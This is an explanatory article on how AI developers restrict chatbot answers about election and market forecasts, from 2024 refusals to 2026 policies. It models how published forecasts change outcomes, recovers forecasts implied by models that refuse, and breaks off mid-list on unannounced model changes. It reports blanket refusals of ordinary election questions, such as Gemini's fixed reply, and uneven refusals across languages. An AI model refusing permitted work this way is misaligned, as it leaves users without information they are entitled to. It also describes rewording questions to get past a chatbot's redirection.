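# AI developers' restrictions on answering election and financial forecasting questions

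## How a forecast can change the event it forecasts

Since late 2023, companies that build AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), have limited what these systems tell people about elections and investments, including predictions of who will win a race or which share will rise. A company might want these limits because predictions are often wrong, or because so many people use the same chatbot. A newspaper columnist's readers also see other columnists' predictions, but a chatbot with a billion users can give much the same answer to everyone who asks. If enough of them act on it, the answer may alter the result. Declining to answer might reduce this effect, or people might get a forecast anyway, perhaps from a worse source.

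Reflexivity is the effect a published forecast has on the event it forecasts when people read it and act on it. Forecasts of votes and share prices can have this effect because the people who produce the outcome can read them, whereas a weather forecast does not affect whether it rains.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. Suppose a widely read forecast puts one candidate ahead. Some undecided voters like to back a winner, or take the lead as a sign that other people know something good about the candidate. They decide to support that candidate, and the lead grows.

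A self-defeating forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. If a published forecast shows a candidate ahead, the candidate's supporters may conclude that the result is safe and stay home. The lead then shrinks, and in a close race it may disappear.

Both reactions can happen at once in different voters. The trailing candidate's supporters may also stay home because the race looks lost, which pushes the result back towards the forecast. The final count shows only the net effect, so a small shift in the total may result from larger movements that mostly cancel out. This is one reason researchers have run experiments on turnout rather than relying on election results alone.

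Financial forecasts can also fulfil or defeat themselves. If a chatbot tells its users that a small company's shares will rise, and many of them buy, their buying pushes up the price. The forecast then looks correct even though nothing about the company has changed. A forecast can defeat itself if it predicts that a share price will jump in January and readers buy in December to get in before the rise. The price then climbs in December, and the January jump doesn't happen.

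Markets have a check on crowd errors that elections lack. An investor who thinks that excited buyers have pushed a price too high can sell, and profit if the price falls back. No equivalent trade can offset voters' mistakes on election day, and voters cannot change their votes afterward.

### The reaction rule

A reaction rule is a formula that gives the outcome as a function of the published forecast. The simplest one for an election with two candidates is:

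outcome = baseline + a × r × (forecast − 50)

The outcome and the forecast are both one candidate's share of the vote, in percent. The baseline is the share the candidate would get if nobody published a forecast. The letter r stands for reach, the share of the relevant population that sees the forecast, from 0 to 1, and a stands for the strength of the response. If a is 0.2 and every voter sees a forecast of 60%, ten points above an even split, the candidate gains two points. The forecast is self-fulfilling if a is positive and self-defeating if a is negative. The formula measures the forecast from 50 because a predicted tie gives voters no leader to join and no safe lead to make them complacent.

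In a hypothetical example, a candidate has baseline support of 52%, the response strength is 0.2 and the reach is 0.5. A forecaster who ignores the audience's response publishes 52%. The response strength times the reach is 0.1, and the forecast is 2 points above 50%, so publishing it raises the candidate's support by 0.2 points. The candidate finishes on 52.2%, which makes the forecast slightly too low.

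A forecaster who knows the rule can allow for it. The forecast that proves correct once published, F, has to equal the outcome it produces:

F = 52 + 0.1 × (F − 50)

Solving this gives 0.9 × F = 47, so F is about 52.2%. Publication moves the vote by about 0.2 points, and the forecast is still right. With the opposite response, an a of −0.2, the correct forecast is about 51.8% and publication costs the candidate roughly 0.2 points. So accuracy alone is no evidence that a forecast had no effect. (For more complicated rules, fixed-point theorems give conditions under which a correct published forecast exists, and the field of performative prediction studies the same loop in machine learning.)

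Under this rule, a forecast that allows for its own effect can widen or narrow a lead but cannot change the winner, provided that a × r stays below 1. This is because F − 50 equals (baseline − 50) divided by (1 − a × r), and dividing by a positive number cannot turn a lead into a deficit. A wrong forecast can change the winner. If the candidate's baseline is 50.1%, the published forecast is 48% and a × r is still 0.1, the candidate loses 0.2 points and finishes on 49.9%. Anyone who checks the forecast afterwards will find that it picked the correct winner, even though it was wrong about the voters' intentions. By this arithmetic, the forecasts most worth suppressing are inaccurate or manipulated ones, especially in close races.

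The rule is crude. Voters may care about who is ahead and hardly at all about the margin, and then moving a forecast from 49% to 51% would matter far more than moving it from 55% to 57%. The strength of the response probably also varies with the source and with how close the election is. For a share price, the forecast and the outcome are percentage changes, and the neutral point is zero instead of 50. Reach then has to count money as well as people, because one fund manager can move a price more than thousands of small investors can. Even so, the formula separates three things that people often confuse when they argue about chatbots: how many people see a forecast, how strongly they react to it, and what number they see.

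### What each response tries to change

Companies mix several approaches to election questions. Prem and Kshirsagar of Princeton University sorted these approaches into four groups during the 2026 midterm campaign. A chatbot may build facts from a trusted source into its answer, reply with neutral information, redirect the user to an outside source, or refuse. Their question types cover how to vote, live results, candidates and ballot measures, and the production of campaign material. A request to predict the winner fits none of these types neatly, and a somewhat different set of responses matters for forecasts.

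When a chatbot refuses to answer a forecasting question, it limits the reach, r, of its forecast. If it gives the forecast to nobody, r is zero.

Withholding also limits how many people see a forecast. The developer has the system make the forecast but does not show it to some or all readers. The developer can still compare the forecast with the result afterwards, which may not be possible if the system refuses to make one.

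Redirection means sending the user to another source, either instead of answering or along with an answer. If people do not follow the link, forecasts reach fewer of them. If they do, whatever is on the other source replaces the chatbot's forecast. An election office's website has no forecast, but a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, shows a price that visitors can read as a probability.

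Hedging means giving a forecast with probabilities, ranges, caveats or disclaimers. It is meant to weaken readers' reactions to the forecast, not to reduce the number of people who see it. Someone who reads "probably, but it is close" may react less than someone who reads a flat prediction, but whether they do is a psychological question that the rule cannot settle.

Randomization means using chance to decide which forecast a reader gets, or whether the reader gets one. Showing the forecast to a random half of the people who ask halves its reach. Under a linear rule, varying the number doesn't change the effect if the average stays the same. If half of readers see 50% and half see 54%, the average is still 52%, and the vote moves exactly as far as if everyone had seen 52%. To cancel the effect, the average has to fall to 50%, so a developer would have to tell many users that the trailing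 candidate is ahead, which is hard to reconcile with honesty. Random variation could also lower a by making people trust the forecasts less, but then it works as a kind of hedging.

Displacement occurs when users take a refused question to another source. The displacement rate is the share of refused users who then get a forecast elsewhere. Displacement can undo much of what a refusal achieves. The table uses the same illustrative election, with a baseline of 52%. Its forecasts allow for their own effect on the election, except where the forecast is fixed at 58%.

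| Response | What changes in the rule | Final vote | Shift from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone who asks | nothing | 52.2% | 0.22 points |
| Hedge, and halve the response | a falls to 0.1 | 52.1% | 0.11 points |
| Answer a random half | r falls to 0.25 | 52.1% | 0.11 points |
| Refuse, with no displacement | r falls to 0 | 52.0% | none |
| Refuse; 60% find an equally good forecast | r falls to 0.3 | 52.1% | 0.13 points |
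| Refuse; 60% find a forecast of 58% | r falls to 0.3, the forecast rises to 58 | 52.5% | 0.48 points |

In the last row, refusing more than doubles the effect because, although fewer people see a forecast, the one they see is much further from 50%. With a displacement rate of 60%, refusing reduces the shift if the substitute forecast is between 50% and about 53.7%, and increases it if the forecast is higher. This assumes that people react equally strongly to both sources, which may well be false. Someone who trusts ChatGPT might give a betting price little weight, or might take it more seriously because money is at stake.

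Users who are refused a forecast may turn to another source. This does harm mainly when that source is less accurate, less open about uncertainty or easier to manipulate than the AI that refused. The danger is smaller if users turn to many different sources rather than the same website, because errors partly cancel when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

### How many people one chatbot reaches

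At its developer conference on September 29, 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). The recap describes these as the company's "collective" users, but chief executive Sam Altman tied the number to ChatGPT on stage (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once. Gemini's total also excludes AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search, which has more than 1 billion monthly users of its own (Free Press Journal, *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*).

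Worldwide totals do not give r for a particular election, which requires the share of the country's voters who see the forecast. For the United States, the closest measure is a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of those surveyed use chatbots at least sometimes and 24% use them daily. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults and Gemini 24%.

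In the same survey, Pew's tables show that 42% of American adults, or 86% of chatbot users, search for information with chatbots. The 42% figure is widely repeated, but not always correctly. Prem and Kshirsagar gave it as a share of all adults, while NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), gave it as a share of chatbot users. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, NPR's version would imply that about 21% of adults search this way, half the true figure.

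Searching for information can mean looking up recipes or train times as well as politics. Only 13% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they get news from chatbots, and Pew's list of uses doesn't include election forecasts or investing. An older but more relevant survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that 27% of voters asked AI tools about elections at least monthly (cited by Prem and Kshirsagar), though most of those questions may not have been about who would win.

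The worked example's reach of 0.5 is therefore high for a single chatbot. If every adult who uses ChatGPT saw the same forecast, r would be 0.44 and the shift about 0.19 points. If the forecast reached only as many people as get news from any chatbot, r would be 0.13 and the shift about 0.05 points. Reach among voters is probably lower still, since about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot and older people vote at higher rates. The effect would matter only in very close races, unless a is much larger than 0.2 or the forecast is badly wrong.

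AI forecasts could still reach many people. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a forecast there could reach more people than one inside a chatbot. People also repeat what they have read to others who never asked for a forecast. The market is concentrated too. In June 2026, ChatGPT received 50% of American prompts across seven assistants and Gemini received 30%, according to figures from the measurement firm Comscore that Rijo reported. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error. ChatGPT's share was down from 70% in January, so a user whom one chatbot refuses has an increasingly familiar alternative.

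When several chatbots repeat the same prediction-market price, it can reach more people than any one of them does. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products before the 2026 midterms, and its researchers told NPR that all seven commonly cited prediction-market sites when asked who was winning.

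## Election questions: what chatbots declined in 2024 and what they answer in 2026

By October 2026, all seven AI products that Innovating for the Public Good tested would discuss who was winning a race. Two years earlier, Google's Gemini would not discuss candidates, and Microsoft's Copilot sent people who asked about elections to a search engine. The companies mostly cited the risk of mistakes as the reason for their 2024 limits, many of which they have since loosened. In both years, they paid little attention to predictions of who would win.

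### Refusals at Google and Microsoft

Google was the first to announce restrictions, on December 19, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google takes steps to prevent abuse of its generative AI tools* (2023). Google said in *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that from early 2024 it would restrict the types of election questions that its chatbot, Bard, and Search Generative Experience, an early form of AI answers in Google Search, would answer. It said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic" but did not specify which questions it meant.

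By March 2024 Google had renamed Bard as Gemini and introduced limits on election questions in the United States and India, as Field reported in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. TechCrunch found that Google was extending the limits to every country with an upcoming election. Anyone who asked about a party, a candidate or a politician got a fixed reply: "I'm still learning how to answer this question. In the meantime, try Google Search." Questions with typos sometimes got a real answer, which suggests that the filter matched particular words rather than the meaning of the question.

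A filter this broad also blocked forecasts. A question about whether Biden would beat Trump named two politicians, so it would have triggered the fixed reply. In the terms of the reaction rule, the reach of Gemini's own forecasts fell to roughly zero. But the reply sent users to Google Search, where one more query could find polls and other people's forecasts, so some displacement to other sources was part of the design. Google did not report in its announcements how many users went on to search.

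Google may also have had political reasons for caution. TechCrunch noted that weeks before the Indian restriction, Gemini had told a user that some people characterized policies of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi as fascist. A deputy minister accused Google of violating Indian law, and the government told technology firms in an advisory to get permission before releasing new AI models. Google mentioned none of this when it explained the restriction.

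On August 30, 2024, Google extended the policy to AI Overviews (the AI summaries above ordinary search results), AI summaries of YouTube live chats, customized versions of Gemini called Gems, and Gemini's image generator, as Axios reported in *Google Extends Election Policies to Most of Its AI Products* (2024). Google explained its reasons more fully this time, writing that users depend on it for current facts about candidates, voting and results, and that "this new technology can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks".

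Microsoft's Copilot also declined election questions in 2024 and pointed users to Bing search. It still declined some of them after the American election. In February 2025, an editor at the technology site Windows Central asked it about the next French elections. Copilot replied that it was "probably not the best resource for something so important" and suggested asking local election authorities, according to the site's *Microsoft says ChatGPT is not better than Copilot* (2025). ChatGPT answered the same question in detail, with tentative dates and a warning that they might change. Some people who saw the exchange on X recommended switching to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Their comments show that some users knew of alternatives, but there were too few to estimate how many people switched.

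### Referrals and banners at other companies

OpenAI announced no general block on election questions, but ChatGPT referred users to other sources for particular facts. From January 2024, it directed Americans who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org (OpenAI, 2024). The site is run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states. Before the European Parliament election that spring, ChatGPT directed users with similar questions to the parliament's voting site. From the US Election Day, November 5, it showed people who asked about results a message recommending the Associated Press (AP), Reuters, or their state or local election board.

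In a November 8 update, OpenAI reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses had pointed to CanIVote.org in the month before the election, and around 2 million had carried the message about results on Election Day and the day after. Voting referrals therefore averaged roughly 33,000 a day, and results referrals averaged about a million, thirty times as many. The gap suggests that far more people turn to a chatbot to learn who is winning than to learn how to vote, though interest in results naturally peaks on election night. Because the figures count messages shown, they don't measure how many people clicked or how many asked more than once.

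The results message also covered some questions about polls. On Election Day, Fortune (2024) asked ChatGPT's search feature about recent polling and got a warning that it "might not have the latest updates", with the same advice to try AP or Reuters. When the reporter asked how polls were doing in the swing states, the chatbot summarized polling data, citing Business Insider. So a user could avoid the redirection, perhaps unknowingly, by rewording the question. Because the message began on Election Day, it could not have affected early voters.

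Anthropic took a lighter approach. In 2024 it added a banner to Claude that pointed users who asked about voting to a trusted source. The rest of its 2024 policy mostly covered misuse, such as spreading misinformation or soliciting votes, according to Prem and Kshirsagar.

xAI acted after a complaint. Shortly after Joe Biden left the presidential race, Grok gave users false information about ballot deadlines in several states. On August 5, 2024, five state election chiefs wrote to X, the social network that hosts Grok. They objected both to the errors and to the ten days that X had taken to correct them, as the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) recounted. On August 21 the company told the Minnesota office that Grok would now direct people who used election-related terms to Vote.gov, a federal government site. The officials had asked it to send people to CanIVote.org instead of answering.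 What X built was weaker: Fortune (2024) found that Grok showed the Vote.gov line first and then answered anyway. A user who wanted a prediction lost nothing by it.

Perplexity, an AI search company, chose to answer election questions, and days before the 2024 election it opened an Election Information Hub with AI-written summaries of candidates and ballot measures. In a statement quoted by Quartz, the company said, "People deserve a clear, easy way to find the information they seek." It relied on outside data for the facts it most needed to get right, using candidate and ballot measure information from Democracy Works (2024), a nonprofit that compiles voting information, and election results from AP.

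### The reasons the companies gave

Google wrote about caution and mistakes, X was responding to false deadlines, and OpenAI wanted to prevent abuse and give people accurate voting information. None of these announcements cites a forecast's effect on voters as a reason for a restriction.

OpenAI's 2024 rules for developers come closest to covering election forecasts. The company barred developers from building applications for political campaigning because it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. It also banned applications that discourage voting, and gave "claiming a vote is meaningless" as an example. A forecast that a race is already decided could also discourage voting. But OpenAI wrote the rule for developers, and it doesn't obviously cover an ordinary ChatGPT answer that gives one candidate a 95% chance of winning, particularly if the estimate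 is sound.

A company's reason for restricting answers determines when it can lift the restriction. A company that refuses because its chatbot makes mistakes can start answering once the chatbot improves or once it has a reliable supplier of facts. The 2024 restrictions were of this kind. For a company worried about reflexivity, the possibility that a forecast changes the outcome, better forecasts and more users would increase the concern, because its answers would reach more people and probably carry more weight with them.

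### What changed by 2026

| Product | In 2024 | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Fixed refusal, with a pointer to Google Search | Answers, with official voting data and AP results |
| AI Overviews | Restricted on election questions from August | Appear for at least some election questions |
| Copilot | Declined and pointed to Bing | Answers; Microsoft has published no policy |
| ChatGPT | Referred users to official sites and news outlets for some facts | Shows official voting data and AP counts in the chat |
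| Claude | Banner on voting questions | Banner, plus web search for current information |
| Grok | Vote.gov line above the answer | Answers; its owner has published no policy |
| Perplexity | Answered, with an election hub | Answers; the hub was inactive in June |

Google made the largest change. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that both Gemini and AI Mode responded to election questions by June 2026. In September, Google announced interactive election tools across Gemini and Search, with polling places and deadlines from state and local governments and Democracy Works, and live results from AP. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), which presented these tools on Google's behalf, did not mention the 2024 refusals or explain why Google had dropped them.

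According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on October 20, ChatGPT now displays registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works. After polls close, it also shows AP's live vote counts for elections in the United States and Brazil. In 2024, users who asked about results got a referral instead. The counts cover votes already cast, so they can't change the race they describe, although an early count in one state could reach people still voting in another.

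Anthropic now tests whether Claude refuses legitimate election requests. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a set of 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests, such as generating election misinformation, and half legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude passes by refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The published examples of legitimate requests don't include asking for a prediction, so a model could score perfectly and still decline to name a likely winner.

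The company also tested whether Claude searches the web when asked about the midterms. It wrote more than 200 questions, each in three versions, on subjects including candidates, polling and key races. The two models searched for 92% and 95% of them. Search matters for forecasts because a chatbot without it relies on training data that may predate the candidates. A chatbot with search can find the latest polls and repeat someone else's estimate.

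Companies also have more reason to avoid refusing than they did in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure political bias in their models, and Bernard points out that both count a refusal to discuss a political topic against the model, even though a chatbot that refuses everyone equally favors nobody. Bernard connects this choice to accusations from the American right that AI companies censor conservative views. Prem and Kshirsagar explain the new openness differently, suggesting that companies may feel more comfortable answering because they think they have found a workable way to be neutral.

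One voter's experience fits this change. Adam Johnson of West Virginia told ChatGPT in September 2026 that it had once answered a political question with just "I can't help you with that". This time it offered to investigate candidates using criteria he chose, and he spent hours going through his ballot with it, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*. The only evidence of the earlier refusal is his memory, and he didn't ask for a forecast.

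The accuracy problem that Google cited in 2024 persists. Innovating for the Public Good sampled answers in October 2026 and found that 13.9% of those about voting procedures were wrong or out of date. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that about 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated on these questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the study used its API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own software, where some safeguards may not be active. The researchers told NPR that they had compared the API with the website and got similar results. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, a separate audit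 of ChatGPT and Google's AI, also found incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions. The companies evidently decided to answer despite some errors, at least when they could link to an official source.

Chatbots still decline some election questions. All five that NPR tested before the midterms at first declined to recommend a candidate, though all except Gemini produced a list to choose from after two or three prompts. Gardner reported that 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If that pattern extends to forecasts, which nobody has measured, Spanish speakers would be more likely to look for forecasts elsewhere.

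### AI answers in ordinary Google Search

Google's default search page still left out AI text on elections when Bernard tried it in June 2026, as it had under the 2024 policy. This exception could matter more than any single chatbot's behavior, because more Americans read AI summaries in search results than use ChatGPT. Bernard called it a quick test and did not list the searches, so the omission may have depended on their wording.

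By the election, Google's AI Overviews no longer left out election questions entirely. Richardson's September announcement listed AI Overviews among the places where Google was adding election tools. Gardner's October analysis of 151,872 answers covered seven products, including AI Overviews. NPR reported that all seven commonly cited betting markets when asked who was winning, so at least some voters who typed that question into Google would have seen an AI answer.

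Gardner does not report how often Google showed no AI text, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Bernard's test in November. Google may have lifted the restriction entirely or kept it for some types of question.

### No category for "who will win"

The question "Who will win the Texas Senate race?" doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types that Prem and Kshirsagar used to compare the companies' policies. It doesn't ask about procedure or request campaign material, and describing the candidates' positions wouldn't answer it.

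The results category comes closest to covering forecasts, since it includes the status of a race as well as live returns. But the companies handle results by showing AP's vote counts or sending users to authoritative sources, and no count exists until polls close. The published policies contain no specific instruction for the weeks before that, when a forecast could still affect whether people vote.

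The gap is understandable. Voting rules have an official source, and American news organizations have long relied on AP for vote counts, but no organization has the same standing for forecasts. Polling averages differ, forecasters build different models, and betting prices reflect the views of whoever is trading. A company that wanted to handle forecasts the way it handles questions about polling places would first have to decide whose forecast to show.

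Without a specific rule, general principles apply, but they don't settle whether a chatbot should answer forecasting questions. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge" users. A published poll is a relevant fact, so this principle seems to favor reporting it, and is hard to reconcile with hiding polls to influence turnout. But a prediction is not quite a fact, and ChatGPT could report every poll accurately without adding a prediction. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints even-handedly, which has little bearing on a question about probabilities. NPR found that Microsoft and Grok's owner, which merged into Musk's SpaceX, published no midterm policy, and that Meta's policy did not mention its chatbot.

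### Tests of the question itself

A good test would ask the consumer version of each chatbot "Who will win?" many times and for many races, and record whether it named a winner, gave a probability, passed on someone else's forecast or declined. No published test from autumn 2026 does all of this.

The study by Innovating for the Public Good covers 63 close races. Its questions come from Google's autocomplete suggestions and include some about projected winners. One version asks who is winning a given race and what the latest polls show, which a chatbot can answer by summarizing polls without predicting anything. The published findings concern errors and the sources cited, and Gardner gives no rate at which the chatbots named a likely winner.

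The best-controlled test comes from Princeton. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) questioned five chatbots ten times each, using free accounts with no history or memory. They posed as an Austin resident who wanted the current odds in the Texas Senate race and a place to bet $100. None of the companies' safeguards prevented the chatbots from helping, and in 48 of the 50 runs they directed the user to a betting venue. But a chatbot can answer a request for odds by looking up a market price, without making its own forecast.

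*What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the marketing firm Evertune, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that none of six AI products would forecast a winner. Evertune ran 63,000 prompts in July, but the four subjects it lists cover only voters' main issues and where parties or candidates stand on them, nationally and in Georgia's Senate race. The chatbots may have offered no forecast because Evertune didn't ask for one. It did ask at least one question outside its list ("who should I vote for"), so it may have asked about winners too, but its claim is weak evidence without the wording or the counts.

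In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, newsletter writer Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, then pick a winner for each chamber of Congress without hedging. All ten picked the Democrats to take both the House and the Senate. When he took the polls away, six switched their Senate pick to the Republicans. This was an informal test of how chatbots respond to pressure, and most users don't forbid hedging. But it shows that in October none of the ten had a firm block on naming a winner.

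Answers can also differ between a company's consumer app and its API. IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* that when researchers at the design studio Convovo asked whom to vote for, the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined, but the same companies' models named a candidate through the API. OpenAI responded that the API doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Recommendations are not forecasts, but anyone who measures forecast refusals through an API could similarly misjudge what the consumer apps decline.

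In another newsletter experiment, Claude's refusals seemed to have more to do with avoiding made-up results than with avoiding influence on the election. For Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said*, Claude and ChatGPT wrote fictional election-night scenes in which a news anchor announces the winner of a real race. ChatGPT never refused. Claude declined about 45% of the time when it had only the names and the date, and about 17% when it also had a briefing on polls and campaign money. In one case it explained that it did not want "to present an invented result as a real projection". If the refusals had been meant to avoid influencing the election, the briefing should have made little difference or even increased them, since a forecast based on real polls is easier to believe. The figures come from the first days of an informal project, and writing a scene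 is not the same as answering a voter.

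## Forecasts implied by models that refuse to forecast

In 2024, language models often refused to say who would win the US presidential election, but users could still ask them how voters felt about the candidates, the economy or the future. The answers can contain an implied forecast, a prediction that users can infer even though the model declines to state one. If implied forecasts are consistent and easy to extract, refusing to forecast withholds very little information. The main evidence comes from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put the same questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024.

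### The questions

The researchers wrote 573 election questions and asked each one in 22 ways, once on its own and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or a request for a one-sentence answer. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an account by MIT CSAIL, where some of the team worked. Of the twelve models, eight had no internet access, three were versions of those eight that the team connected to Google Search, and one was Perplexity's, which had search built in.

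One group of 110 questions asked directly for predictions, including the winner, the electoral votes, the result in each state, and the popular vote by age, income and other characteristics. Another 164 questions concerned exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted. Pollsters keep their questions secret until election day, so the researchers wrote 41 likely ones based on past elections. For each, a model had to predict the percentage choosing each answer among four groups: all voters, Kamala Harris's voters, Donald Trump's voters and Joe Biden's voters. Biden had left the race on July 21, but the researchers kept him in so that their series would be comparable over time.

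Many of the models refused to predict the election result, though Cen and colleagues don't report how often. A model could refuse one question and still answer a related one. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to say how men and women would split between Harris and Trump, but on September 23 it predicted that 42% of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favorable opinion of Harris and 51% an unfavorable one.

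### Working out an implied vote share

Suppose a model predicts that 46% of all voters will answer "yes" to some exit-poll question. It also predicts "yes" from 70% of candidate A's voters and 30% of candidate B's. If everyone votes for A or B, the figure for all voters has to be a weighted average of the other two, and the weights are the candidates' vote shares. Writing w for A's share:

46 = 70 × w + 30 × (1 − w)

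This simplifies to 16 = 40 × w, so w is 0.4. The three guesses together imply that A will get 40% of the vote and lose, although nobody asked the model who would win.

The real calculation included three candidates, allowed several possible answers to each question, and combined the guesses from every day up to November 5. A computer searched for the best-fitting weights that did not produce negative vote shares. A second version included only Harris and Trump.

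The method is sensitive to small changes in the guesses. In the example, raising the figure for all voters from 46% to 51% would put A ahead with 52.5%. The method is even more sensitive when the guesses for the two candidates' supporters are close. If they had been 52% for A's voters and 48% for B's, each extra point in the figure for all voters would add 25 points to A's implied share.

Some guesses within the same set also contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted that a certain percentage of all voters would expect life to be better for the next generation, but gave a higher percentage for each of the three candidates' supporters. This is impossible because the figure for all voters is an average of the figures for the three groups. The researchers dropped questions for which they found no workable solution, but they kept this one, so at least one of the published vote shares is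 a rough fit to contradictory answers.

### Two different winners

The implied winner depended on the exit-poll question. GPT-4o's guesses about education, immigration and climate change implied an electorate with more Harris voters than Trump voters. Its guesses about the candidates, the next generation and how well the federal government was working implied more Trump voters. Most questions about issues pointed to Harris, but MIT CSAIL lists taxes among the questions that pointed to Trump. The patterns were different for the other models.

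GPT-4o seems to have produced each percentage separately, from whatever its training text associated with that question, rather than from a single forecast. If training had merely stopped the model from stating a forecast, different questions should have recovered roughly the same number. However, the method is sensitive enough that small errors in the guesses could have produced inconsistent numbers even if the model did have a forecast.

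Either way, these implied shares probably moved very few votes. To find them, a user would have had to ask at least three questions and then do the algebra. Users who started from different exit-poll questions would have found different winners, and under a linear reaction rule, opposite effects partly cancel. More people would see the shares if somebody published them as ChatGPT's secret prediction, but those people would then be reacting to a published forecast like any other.

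### Answers that need no algebra

A more realistic worry is that a model refuses to name a winner but answers questions that voters would treat as nearly the same thing, so users can draw a conclusion without any special method. In the days before September 15, the version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with search gave the researchers answers in which recent polls showed more confidence in Harris than in Trump on the economy. Over the next few days, some of its answers described voters as split.

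Such answers can also be badly wrong. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used the same dataset to compare nine of the models with five national polls. The polls showed opinion of Harris almost evenly divided. The typical model put her favorable rating at about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points too high, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo averaged well above 80%. Estimates for Trump were closer, and were too high or too low depending on the poll. Access to search did not reliably help. These figures are averages over the whole campaign and hide some large swings. On September 23, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Harris at 42%, which was, if anything, too low.

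Someone who reads that 80% of voters like a candidate could reasonably expect that candidate to win, even though a favorable rating is not a vote share. Under the reaction rule, only inaccurate forecasts can change the winner, so refusing to say "Harris will win" while still giving the 80% figure may do little to protect the election. How many voters asked such questions is unknown.

The refusals were also uneven. Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Harris's favorable rating but gave figures for Trump's. Gemini 1.0 Pro declined the Harris question when it had no internet access, while the version with search answered it and came closer to the polls than most. In one refusal, Claude 3 Haiku wrote that it aimed to avoid "making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes". That is close to a concern about reflexivity, which the companies never mentioned in their announcements. But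 a model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of why its developer trained it to refuse. Parikh and colleagues conjecture that the refusals reflect deliberate safeguards against misleading predictions.

### The shift of September 3, 2024

Because the questions stayed the same, Cen and colleagues could also see when the answers changed. They converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the same model's average answer to that question. News could not affect the models without internet access, and the team had set their randomness to the minimum, so a lasting jump in their answers had to come from a change in the models or the systems around them.

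Jumps appeared on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October 2 jump affected only GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's move to a newer version of the model. Nobody has explained the other two. The September 3 jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in answers about predictions and exit polls, and absent from answers about how elections work.

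The change itself was slight, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused both before and after it. Before September 3, the model typically answered the question about men's and women's votes by saying that accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards it apologized, said it could not predict the result "with any certainty" and called any percentages "purely speculative". A change later that month was more substantial. On September 24 the model declined to break down the vote by income. The next day it declined again but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

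It would be an odd coincidence if Anthropic and OpenAI had both adjusted their election answers on the same day. The researchers had also requested a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should not have changed. The shift may have come from their own software. They switched to a different Perplexity model around September 3, so they were evidently editing their setup around then, though nothing in the paper connects this to the shift. The episode shows that outsiders can detect a change in election answers without being able to tell who caused it, but it is weaker evidence that a developer secretly changed its models.

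Better evidence of unannounced changes comes from the 2026 campaign. For 30 days from September 13, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used ordinary consumer chat pages to ask five chatbot configurations to rate the effects of past presidential decisions and possible reforms. Three services changed with little or no sign to the user:

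- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Normally it rated at most 2.5% of the presidential decisions as having no material effect. On those days the figure was 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, and words of doubt appeared about twice as often in its comments. Anthropic's published instructions for the model had not changed.
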